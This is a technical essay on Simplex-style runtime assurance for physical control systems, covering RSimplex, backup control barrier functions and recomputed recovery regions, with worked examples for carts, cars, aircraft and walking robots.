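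Switching to the recovery controller after a model alarm is a sensible default for a car or a delivery robot, which can stop. The case for switching is weakest for a machine that can't, such as an aircraft. Damage to an aircraft would probably trigger the alarm, and the adaptive controller that has learned to fly the damaged aircraft may be the only one that can. Designers therefore need evidence about how the recovery controller performs on changed aircraft before they make the handover automatic.

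Engineers can sometimes restore the proof by choosing the alarm level carefully. If the cart's monitor raises an alarm when θ falls below 0.7, the ellipse is still invariant, so a handover is provably safe as long as the state is in the ellipse and θ stays above 0.604. The gap between 0.7 and 0.604 has to cover measurement error and any further weakening during the delay. RSimplex similarly combines an uncertainty monitor with a recovery controller designed to tolerate some change in the plant. This works only for kinds of error that the designers anticipated and that show up before the recovery begins.

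A faulty sensor could also trigger the alarm, because both the model monitor and the dynamic consistency check in ASTM F3269 detect a mismatch without identifying its cause. The 2018 theorems don't cover this case because they assume that sensor errors stay within their bounds.

When the alarm comes during normal operation, the system can respond less drastically than by handing control to the recovery controller. For example, a car can slow from 20 to about 14 m/s, which halves its braking distance whether the true deceleration is 8 or 4 m/s², provided it is constant. The system does not need to identify what is wrong to do this, and the advanced controller can keep control if the system also enforces a lower speed limit.

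*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored assumption, the signal, the threshold, the required response and a deadline for that response. The deadline matters most for a model monitor. On the slippery road, the system has to detect the change and start braking at least 50 m from the obstacle. Designers have to calculate this deadline from the true braking limit, because the faulty model would put it at 25 m, which is too close for the car to stop.

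## Recovery controllers that tolerate a bounded change in the plant

A model alarm is most useful if some controller on board can still control the changed plant. Designers can build a recovery controller for this purpose and prove it safe on every plant that stays within a stated distance of the plant model, rather than on that model alone.

A physical failure can invalidate the original Simplex design, so *L1Simplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2013) replaced the fixed recovery controller with an adaptive one, which estimates how far the plant departs from the model and corrects its commands accordingly. *RSimplex* (Wang and colleagues, 2018) extended the adaptive design to nonlinear model errors and added a second type of recovery controller.

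### How RSimplex works

RSimplex describes the plant by

x' = Ax + Bu + f_k(x, t)

A and B form the usual linear model. The last term is the unknown model error. Before any failure it is f_0, which should be small, and the k-th physical failure changes it to f_k. For example, damaged wheels on a cart add friction that depends on the cart's speed.

Rearranging the equation gives f_k = x' − Ax − Bu, so a computer could calculate the error if it knew x'. But it would have to differentiate the sensor readings, which amplifies their noise. The *uncertainty monitor* avoids this step. In its simplest form it keeps an internal variable z and computes

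z' = −ωz − ω²x − ωAx − ωBu
σ̂ = z + ωx

where ω sets how fast the monitor reacts. Differentiating the second line and substituting the first gives

σ̂' = ω(f_k − σ̂)

The output σ̂ therefore equals the model error passed through a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through with a short lag and suppresses those much faster than ω. The command u cancels out, so the output is correct even when the advanced controller issues random commands.

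Suppose the cart's track suddenly tilts by ten degrees, so that gravity accelerates the cart by 1.7 m/s². With ω = 100 per second, the monitor's output reaches 95% of this value in 0.03 seconds.

RSimplex switches to the recovery controller under either of two rules. The first applies when σ̂ is larger than a healthy plant could make it. Designers know a bound for the healthy plant, ‖f_0‖ ≤ l_0‖x‖ + b_0, and the switching logic passes this bound through the same kind of filter to obtain a threshold that varies with the state. If the bound and the sensor readings are right, only a physical failure can push σ̂ over the threshold. The second rule, which is the traditional one, applies when the state is moving outwards and reaches the edge of the recovery region, which Wang and colleagues call the safety envelope.

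The simpler of the two recovery controllers subtracts the monitor's estimate from an ordinary feedback command:

u = Kx − σ̂

For the cart, only the acceleration part of σ̂ enters the command. On the tilted track, feedback alone would leave the cart at rest 0.85 m from the middle. The correction adds 1.7 m/s² of uphill acceleration, and the cart returns to the middle.

The other recovery controller uses L1 adaptive control. It predicts the state, compares the prediction with the measured state, and rapidly adjusts its estimate of the model error to reduce the difference. The controller keeps this estimate within the known bounds and filters it before using it to correct the command.

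Neither controller cancels the error completely, because the filter lags, so the recovery region must allow for the remaining error. Designers start with an ideal, error-free model, x' = (A + BK)x, and find an invariant ellipsoid for it inside the safe set. They then prove that the real state stays within a distance ε of the ideal one, and shrink the ellipsoid until every state in it is at least ε from the original boundary. If the handover happens inside the smaller ellipsoid, the ideal state never leaves it, so the real state never leaves the original ellipsoid.

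The distance ε depends on how large the model error may become. Suppose that after any failure ‖f_k‖ is at most L‖x‖ + b. Let ρ be the greatest length of the ideal state, and let q measure how far a model error of size 1 can push the corrected plant from the ideal path. The real state is at most ρ + ε long, so the deviation is at most q(L(ρ + ε) + b). Setting this equal to ε gives

ε = q(Lρ + b)/(1 − qL)

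provided that qL is less than 1.

For the cart with ω = 100 and an error that affects only its acceleration, q is about 0.022. The longest state vector in the ellipse V ≤ 1 has length 2.29. These values give the following results.

| Error bound | ε | Highest speed at the middle | Acceleration the actuator may have to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 2.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s² |
| L = 1, b = 2 | 0.10 | 1.8 m/s | 10.4 m/s² |
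| L = 2, b = 4 | 0.20 | 1.5 m/s | 14.7 m/s² |
| L = 4, b = 8 | 0.42 | 1.0 m/s | 23.2 m/s² |
| L = 8, b = 16 | 0.92 | no region left | |

The second row is a good tradeoff. The constant part of its bound corresponds to a slope of nearly 12 degrees, compared with the nearly eight degrees that the uncorrected controller could tolerate, and the permitted speed is only a tenth lower. Each further doubling of the bound reduces the permitted speed by a larger amount, until the margin is wider than the ellipse.

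A slower filter would increase ε. With ω = 10, the bound in the second row would leave a top speed of only about 0.1 m/s. A faster filter would reduce ε, but Wang and colleagues warn that a very fast one can reduce the stability margin. Raising the feedback gain K also has a limit, because it can stretch the ellipsoid so much that little or nothing remains after the shrinking.

The RSimplex theorems put no limit on the command, so they do not account for the actuator demand shown in the last column. At the edge of the ellipse, the feedback alone already uses all of the cart's 6.08 m/s². The correction adds to that, so designers would need a stronger actuator or a smaller region.

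Preparing several recovery controllers, each with its own region, can restore some of the advanced controller's room to operate. The advanced controller may then operate anywhere in the union of these regions, and at a handover the switching logic picks a recovery controller whose region contains the current state. Wang and colleagues point out that this also works for ordinary Simplex.

### What RSimplex assumes

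The RSimplex proof depends on these assumptions about failures:

1. Engineers know bounds on the size and slope of f_k for every failure. At x = 0 its size is at most b_k, and between any two states in the safe set it changes by at most l_k times the distance between them.
2. At least a minimum time T passes between physical failures.
3. Sensors and actuators do not fail.
4. Software fails only in the advanced controller.

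The first assumption requires knowledge of failures that have not happened yet. The second excludes a rapid series of failures, such as a structure breaking up piece by piece. For the L1 controller, the proven bound on the deviation grows as T gets shorter.

The third assumption excludes several of the earlier failures, including the cart's weakened motor and the car's weak brakes, because the model error in those cases depends on the command, and f_k depends only on the state and the time. An aircraft that loses part of a wing may also lose an aileron. RSimplex could then compensate for the changed airflow within its bounds, but its proof would not cover the missing aileron.

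The proof also treats time as continuous, so the second switching rule acts the instant the state reaches the edge. A digital version would need an extra margin for the time between decisions, like the one in the forward rule.

### Simulated failures

Wang and colleagues first tried the monitor on a simulated inverted pendulum on a cart. They sent the cart random commands between 0 and 6 and raised its friction coefficient to 10 at t = 4 to represent damaged wheels. The monitor's output crossed the threshold almost immediately. When they repeated the test with the monitor-based recovery controller, the pendulum swung slightly for a short time, then settled without exceeding its limits.

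Their longer series of tests simulated the pitching motion of an aircraft. A physical failure tripled the size of the disturbance, and they ran the simulation 5,000 times, varying the starting state and failure time. The monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of runs.

The monitor did not detect a different failure, which also tripled the disturbance but raised its frequency from 2.5 to 150 cycles per second. The filter lets through only about a tenth of a vibration that fast, so by calculation the monitor's output would have fallen to about a third of its earlier size even as the disturbance tripled. Wang and colleagues reply that if such a failure drives the state outwards, the second rule will still trigger a handover at the edge of the region. The plant stays safe but takes much longer to settle.

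Another test combined software and physical failures. At 0.25 seconds the advanced controller began commanding random elevator deflections between −150 and 150. The state reached the edge of the region at 0.56 seconds, and the L1 recovery controller took over. Physical failures followed at 1 and 2 seconds, and the later one made the periodic part of the disturbance ten times its original size. The state left the smaller region for a while but stayed inside the original ellipsoid, as the theory predicts.

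These results support the mathematics but provide little evidence about real damage, because the simulated plant was the designers' own A and B plus an error of the kind they had assumed. The simulation also evidently ignored the actuator's limits, since no real elevator turns through 150 degrees.

### Adding the bound to a predicted recovery

Other methods do not change the recovery controller but add the error bound to the prediction. These methods build on *backup control barrier functions*, a kind of safety filter. In each cycle, the filter simulates the recovery controller for the next T seconds. The simulated plant must stay in the safe set and finish in a backup set, a smaller region where the recovery controller can keep it indefinitely. The filter then changes the advanced controller's command as little as possible while keeping such a recovery available.

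Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, allow for an unknown disturbance of size at most ξ. They surround the simulated path with a tube that contains every path the disturbed plant could take. After τ seconds, its radius is

(ξ/M)(e^(Mτ) − 1)

where M limits how fast the modelled motion can change from one state to another. The whole tube must stay in the safe set, and its end must lie in the backup set.

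The paper's first example is essentially the car driving at a wall, with acceleration and braking of up to 1 m/s², ξ = 0.08 and M = 1. Applying the formula with a prediction time of 1.25 seconds shows how much room the tube takes up.

| What the design allows for | Distance needed at 1 m/s |
|---|---|
| No error | 0.50 m |
| Braking weaker by 0.08 m/s² | 0.54 m |
| Any disturbance of size 0.08 | 0.60 m |
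| The tube | 0.67 m |

If engineers knew that only the brakes were uncertain, they would need 4 cm of extra room. The bound limits the size of the error but not where it acts, so they must also allow for the distance shrinking faster than the speed implies, which adds another 6 cm. The tube formula adds the last 7 cm because it overestimates how far the paths can separate.

The overestimate grows quickly with the prediction time T. At the end of the prediction the car must have stopped, with the tube's radius to spare, so its speed can be at most T − 0.08(e^T − 1). The highest speed this allows is 1.6 m/s, when T is about 2.5 seconds. The same limit applies even a kilometre from the wall, although brakes that deliver at least 0.92 m/s² could stop the car within that distance from more than 40 m/s. Doubling ξ lowers the maximum speed to 1.0 m/s, and doubling ξ again lowers the maximum to less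 than 0.5 m/s.

Van Wijk and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which lengthening the prediction first enlarges the region and then shrinks it. They can use a tighter formula if the recovery controller draws neighbouring paths together, because the tube then stops growing. In their second example, a spacecraft must not turn faster than 1 radian per second. Under a changing disturbance, the ordinary method broke this limit several times, while the robust method stayed within it.

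The published figures for the spacecraft, however, don't meet the theorem's condition that the recovery controller can hold the spacecraft in the backup set against every disturbance within the bound. The largest disturbance is 0.1 rad/s². Cancelling it about either of the two heavier axes, where the moment of inertia is 12 kg·m², takes a torque of 1.2 newton metres, and the spacecraft can apply only 1. The proof therefore doesn't explain why the simulated run was safe. Designers need to check that the actuators can overcome the largest disturbance the controller is specified to tolerate.

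### Estimating the error to recover the lost room

The tube is wide because it allows for the worst disturbance at every moment, even when the real one is small. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) narrows the tube by estimating the disturbance during operation. One of its estimators uses the same equation as the RSimplex monitor. The filter includes the estimate in its prediction, so the tube has to cover only the estimation error and any change in the disturbance during the recovery.

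If the disturbance is at most δ and changes at a rate of at most δ_v, the estimation error after t seconds is at most

δe^(−λt) + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is the speed of the estimator. In one of their tests, δ was 0.08 and δ_v was 0.016. With λ = 5 per second, the error bound would fall from 0.08 to less than 0.004 within a second. In the simulations, the new method allowed the vehicle to approach the boundary faster than the 2024 method did, and it stayed safe. The ordinary method did not.

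The gain depends on a second bound, the limit on how fast the disturbance changes. Such a limit is reasonable for wind or gradual wear but not for a sudden failure, which can change the dynamics almost instantly. RSimplex permits sudden changes as long as enough time passes between them.

Neither approach covers an actuator whose effect differs from the model's prediction by an amount proportional to the command. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by treating the model error as a set of unknown constants, such as mass, drag and the effect of thrust, each within a known range. An estimator calculates each constant and a proven limit on the estimation error, and that limit shrinks as informative data arrive.

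In simulation, a quadrotor had to deliver a payload near a wall and was about 59% heavier than in its nominal model, so the same thrust accelerated it 37% less. The ordinary filter intervened too late, and the quadrotor dropped below its minimum height. With the adaptive filter, it stayed within every limit.

The proof assumes that the unknown quantities are constant. If the quadrotor's mass changes in flight, the new value may still lie in the original range but outside the much narrower one that the estimator has reached. The filter would then use too small a margin. An engineer would have to widen the range whenever the mass could have changed, for example after the quadrotor picked up a load.

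Daş and colleagues also note that their robust filter's tightened region may be empty, especially at the start, when the constants are least certain, and that the filter may find no permitted command. If this happens during operation, their system switches to the recovery controller, as in Simplex. That controller must already tolerate the entire original range, so estimation loosens the advanced controller's limits but doesn't make the recovery controller easier to design.

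### From a correct model to a bounded error

All these designs replace premise 6, that the plant behaves as modelled, with the weaker premise that the plant differs from the model by no more than a stated bound. Premise 6 is the special case in which the bound is zero. No real machine satisfies it exactly, but one can satisfy the weaker premise. If the plant does so and the other assumptions hold, premises 2 and 3 hold for the real plant as well as the modelled one.

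Engineers might get the bound wrong too, but a range is easier to defend than an exact value. An operator can weigh a drone's payload and check that it is below the maximum, although no one can show that the drone weighs exactly what its model assumes. Daş and colleagues suggest taking ranges from system identification (fitting the model to measured data), nominal specifications or physical limits. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest simulation or test data for the size and rate of a disturbance.

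The evidence for these bounds is good for changes in payload and weather but much weaker for damage. Later flights could exceed the largest error seen in testing, and few teams would deliberately damage a wing in flight to collect more data. Simulating the damage relies on another model. The bounds are therefore likely to be the least certain numbers in the design for the failures that RSimplex is meant to handle.

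A wide bound shrinks the recovery region, so a team that wants better performance has an incentive to narrow the bound. Daş and colleagues mention tightening the initial range or shortening the prediction as ways to avoid an empty region. A tighter range is legitimate if new measurements support it. If the team tightens the range only because the old one left too little room, the computed region grows but the plant remains as uncertain as before.

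Another approach uses probabilities instead of a strict bound. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) estimates the probability that the plant will reach an unsafe state, and rejects the advanced controller's command if that probability exceeds a set maximum. Rare, very large disturbances then don't rule out every command. But engineers must know the distribution of the disturbances, and the method assumes that they are independent over time. Independence may be a fair approximation for brief gusts, but a bent wing pushes the aircraft the same way in every cycle. The guarantee also covers only a limited time, because the risk accumulates.

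The theorems guarantee nothing outside the bound, although the plant may still be safe. RSimplex also gives no warning that the bound no longer holds. Its alarm threshold comes from the healthy plant's bound, l_0 and b_0, so an alarm indicates that something has failed but not whether the recovery controller can handle the failure.

The same monitor could supply part of this missing information if, after a handover, the system compared σ̂ with a second threshold, calculated from the largest error that the recovery controller can tolerate. If σ̂ crossed this threshold, the proof would no longer apply, and the system could alert a pilot or land at once. A σ̂ below the threshold would be weaker evidence that the proof still applies, because the filter hides fast vibrations and some errors appear only in states that the plant has not reached yet.

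Some of the RSimplex team also contributed to *Engineering Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Kirlik, Hovakimyan and colleagues), which outlines a two-step fault diagnosis. A quick, rough estimate of the fault is used to select a suitable recovery controller. A slower analysis then builds a more accurate model of the damaged plant, which is used to choose a new advanced controller.

Damage can change the safety limits as well as the dynamics. A cracked wing may break under a load it could previously bear, so the safe set shrinks. Wang and colleagues expect serious failures to have this effect and leave adjusting the recovery region to future work. Without that adjustment, the recovery region can be too large even if the error in the dynamics is well within its bound.

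## Recomputing the recovery region during operation

A recovery region that covers every plant within a wide error bound may be too small to be useful. Recomputing the region during operation could enlarge it, because a running system has information that its designers lacked. Researchers call two ways of doing this "adaptive". Some systems extend the safety proof to new states but keep the same plant model, so they do not reduce model error. Others replace the model with one that describes current conditions, and only these can help when premise 6 is false.

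### Proofs on demand

*Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that keeps the plant model. The system starts with a small recovery region and enlarges it where the advanced controller would steer the plant.

1. Before operation, a reachability tool follows the modelled plant under the recovery controller until no new states appear. If none of the states is unsafe, they form the initial region.
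2. In each cycle, the switching logic applies the forward rule to this region.
3. If the rule calls for a handover, the software first widens the predicted state into a small box and follows the recovery controller from there. The proof succeeds if every path leads into the known region, or into sets the software has just computed, without becoming unsafe.
4. After a success, the software adds the new states to the region and the advanced controller keeps command. If the proof fails or takes too many steps, the recovery controller takes over.

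This system stores each proof for the next visit, whereas real-time reachability repeats its calculation in every cycle. The system can also enforce deadlines, such as requiring a racing car to leave the kerb within two time units.

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), by the same team, extends the method. If the recovery controller can't recover from a state, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known region and adds it to the recovery controller. In a small example, a quantity must stay at or below 8, and it either rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each cycle. A proof on demand extends the region from 2 up to 4. At 6, the original recovery controller would let the quantity keep rising past 8. Two "down" commands bring it back to 4, so the software adds them and extends the region to 6.

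Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car on the Spielberg and Silverstone racetracks. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each proof took less than a second, and each check without a proof took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed many proofs, and the number then settled at around 40 per lap because the car never began two laps in exactly the same position.

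Over seven and a half laps with no initial region, the smallest boxes led to 2,945 extensions and 123 interventions by the recovery controller. Boxes four times as wide led to fewer extensions (803) but more interventions (268), because a larger box is more likely to contain a state that the proof can't cover. Searching for new recovery commands was much slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend running the search in a simulator before deployment.

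All these proofs use one fixed model, as do the online checks in Black-Box Simplex. The model treats the car as a point that can change speed instantly, so when the recovery controller steers to the middle of the road and stops, stopping takes no distance. A real car braking at 10 m/s² from 50 m/s travels 125 m before stopping. The simplification is reasonable for demonstrating the algorithm, but on a real track the software could approve a position from which the car would run off the road, and store that approval for later laps.

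### A recovery controller for the current state

A group that includes Sha recomputes the recovery controller itself in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) and *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025). Both papers aim to let robots learn in the real world without leaving their safety limits. The advanced controller is a neural network that learns by trial and error.

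1. The switching logic detects that the measured state x_k has reached an inner boundary, which the designers fixed inside the safety limits.
2. The software enters x_k into known equations of motion and obtains the matrices A and B of a linear model for that state.
3. It chooses a target x* = χx_k, between the present state and the resting point. With χ = 0.25, the value in the 2024 experiments, the target reduces every state variable to a quarter.
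4. A solver searches for a gain F and a matrix P that satisfy linear matrix inequalities like those for the Lyapunov ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is now centred on the target, and forms a local safe region that the group calls a patch.
5. The recovery controller issues u = Fe, where e = x − x* is the distance from the target. The 2024 design returns command after a fixed number of cycles, ten in the experiments. The 2025 design returns it when the plant is back inside the inner boundary.

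While the recovery controller is in command, the real plant moves according to

e⁺ = Ae + Bu + h(e)

where h is the remaining model error. The proof in Real-DRL requires hᵀPh ≤ κ everywhere in the patch. With V = eᵀPe, the inequalities then ensure that

V⁺ ≤ αV + (1 + 1/φ)κ

where the designers choose α between 0 and 1 and φ above 0. V shrinks in each cycle, but the error can push it up again, so it approaches a floor instead of zero.

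Suppose α = 0.9, φ = 1 and χ = 0.25, the inner boundary is at 60% of the safety limits, and the patch extends 80% of the limits to either side of the target. The floor is then 20κ, and V must fall below about 0.316 to guarantee that the plant is back inside the inner boundary.

| Error bound κ | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| below 0.016 | the plant stays safe and returns |
| 0.016 to 0.05 | the plant stays safe but may never return |
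| above 0.05 | nothing, because the plant may leave the patch |

Engineers can't fully check this bound in advance, because it measures the error with a matrix P that the solver chooses only at the handover.

The 2024 proof uses a different bound and has a gap. It treats the error as at most proportional to the distance from the target, and therefore zero at the target. But its stated assumption limits only how quickly the error changes from one state to another, so the error can also have a constant part. The error has a constant part in one of the group's test systems, a pole balanced on a cart. If the target is a pole leaning at 0.15 radians, the controller commands no force there, but the pole falls and gains about 0.13 rad/s in one cycle. The fixed bound in Real-DRL allows for this kind of error.

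### What the update corrects

Recomputing A and B removes an error that arises when the model is linearised only once, around the upright position. According to the group's equations, a given force turns the pole 22% less strongly at 0.6 radians than when it is upright. The fixed model would therefore overestimate how strongly the recovery controller can turn the pole at large angles, where this matters most.

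But the matrices change only with the measured state, through fixed equations. The cart-pole equations contain no friction term, although the researchers tested the system by changing the friction. In the walking robot's equations, A depends only on the roll, pitch and yaw angles, and B is constant, so putting a weight on the robot's back changes neither matrix at a given orientation. The weight's effect is part of h, and the proof covers it only if h stays within its bound. For damage and changes in mass or friction, these are therefore bounded-error designs like those in the previous section.

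Mao and colleagues accept that the model error may exceed its bound, for example in a disaster area or a snow squall. They add a mechanism that estimates the error from measurements, detects when it exceeds the bound, and adjusts the command to compensate. This resembles the correction in RSimplex and comes closer to updating the model, although it can correct the error only after measuring it.

Even an updated linear model has to remain accurate throughout the recovery. If the recovery moves the pole from 0.6 to 0.15 radians, the force becomes 26% more effective. Matrices computed at either angle are wrong at the other, so κ must cover this difference as well as any error in the equations.

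### Tests on walking robots

Cao and colleagues tested their system on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They trained its neural network in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s, then commanded the real robot to walk at 0.35 m/s. The robot had to keep its body within 12 cm of the commanded height and stay within limits on speed and heading. The trained network broke these limits on the real robot. A copy that kept learning for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, without a recovery controller, broke them too. With the recovery controller, the robot stayed within the limits from the first episode.

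The network also learned from the recoveries, because the system stored the recovery controller's commands as training examples. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the researchers switched off the recovery controller and the robot still walked safely. However, as with the retraining in Neural Simplex, the network could learn the wrong behaviour if the model is wrong.

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) applies the same teaching method to a robot that walks from flat onto uneven ground. Real-DRL tested a real robot under three combinations of disturbances that its network had not encountered in training, and reports that the robot stayed safe in all of them. The disturbances were a load of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back, kicks, sideways pushes, random errors added to the network's commands and a computer fault.

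These tests show that the recovery controller can work on a plant that differs from its equations. The equations contain no payload, so the controller's success is due mainly to the tolerance for error, not to the recomputed matrices. The evidence is mostly plots and videos of individual runs, so it doesn't establish a failure rate.

Mao and colleagues also compared several systems in a simulation with uneven ground and unexpected ice. After two waypoints, Neural Simplex collided with an obstacle and another runtime assurance design fell. The new recovery controller alone reached all four waypoints in 55.5 seconds. Adding the learned controller cut the time to 45.3 seconds and energy use by 19%. The older designs differ from the new one in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recomputing the model.

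### What a fitted model could gain

The cart example shows what a system could gain by measuring the plant's condition and recomputing the recovery region to match. The actuator's strength θ varies between 0.3 and 1, while the recovery controller remains u = −2x1 − 3x2. The table gives the highest mid-track speed that a Lyapunov ellipse allows.

| True strength | Region fixed for θ = 1 | Region fixed for all θ from 0.3 to 1 | Region recomputed for the true θ |
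|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 | 2.0 m/s, no longer proven | 1.2 m/s | 1.75 m/s |
| 0.3 | 2.0 m/s, the cart can hit the buffer | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

A robust region is safe in every row, but it always restricts the advanced controller to what would be safe with the actuator at its weakest. Recomputation removes that restriction while the actuator is healthy. In the worst case, both methods allow 1.2 m/s.

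The gain depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the software estimates θ as 0.5 when the true value is 0.3, it allows a speed of 1.75 m/s. At that speed the cart needs 1.15 m to turn round, but the buffer is at 1 m. A system that makes full use of an estimate tolerates less error in that estimate than a robust design does. Ordinary operation may not supply the data for a good estimate of limits such as maximum braking.

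The system must also recompute the threshold at which it hands over. In both of the group's designs, the inner boundary is fixed at design time. On the slippery road, a recovery controller that learned the true braking force only at the handover would still start braking too late.

### When the region shrinks

The safety proof for the forward rule requires the plant to be inside the recovery region at every decision. Proofs on demand preserve this condition because they only add states to the region, but a new model can remove states. If the cart is moving at 1.9 m/s when the estimate drops from 1 to 0.5, the cart is then outside the region, and no proof covers its recovery. Designers therefore need a limit on how fast the plant can change, and must keep the cart far enough inside the current region that it will also be inside the next one.

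The walking-robot designs avoid part of this problem by building a new patch around the state at each handover. This works only if the inequalities have a solution at that state. Cao and colleagues chose their parameters to keep the inequalities solvable, but their theorem assumes a solution and doesn't prove that one exists for every state.

### Deadlines

An on-demand proof can finish late without harm because the system uses the recovery controller in the meantime, and that controller's existing recovery region remains valid under the model. But if the software is still computing the recovery controller itself, the plant may have no valid controller to switch to.

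Cao and colleagues report that solving the inequalities usually takes 10 to 40 milliseconds, which can exceed the 33-millisecond control cycle of their cart-pole system. They therefore run the solver continuously in parallel, using the latest state, so that a solution is ready at handover. That solution may be slightly out of date. In their model, the pole can turn at up to 4.5 rad/s, or 0.18 radians in 40 milliseconds. They write that the inequalities take the delay into account, but the published ones contain no explicit delay term, so the error bound would have to cover it.

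They also found that their Python solver was less consistent than a MATLAB version, but chose it for the robot because exchanging data with MATLAB would have added delay. Mao and colleagues have since written a faster solver in C and measured its resource use on four platforms. A faster solver helps, but a safety case also needs a proven maximum solve time and a plan for cycles in which the solver finds no solution.

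### Verifying the software that updates

With a fixed region, engineers can run the solver once, check its answer with a second tool and store a few numbers in the aircraft. If the region changes during operation, the safety argument also depends on the software that estimates the model, the solver and the code that installs the result. Sensor errors become more serious because a bad measurement can corrupt the model as well as the state estimate. The software of Maderbacher and colleagues also changes the recovery controller when it finds new recovery commands.

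Engineers could verify a small program that checks the solver's solutions, rather than the whole solver. Checking F and P is easier than finding them, because the program only has to test whether a few matrices are positive definite. For the walking robot, the largest of these is 20 by 20. The program would reject any bad solution, much as the switching logic rejects bad commands. It would confirm that the recovery controller suits A, B and κ, but not that these describe the robot.

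Many machines don't need to update the recovery region in the middle of a manoeuvre. A delivery drone's mass changes when it picks up a parcel, so the operator can weigh the parcel, recompute the region on the ground and check the result with slower, independent tools before take-off. For payloads, this would provide much of the benefit of an in-flight update without a deadline in milliseconds. It would not help with ice or damage in flight, where the system must either update the region quickly or rely on one that was already wide enough.
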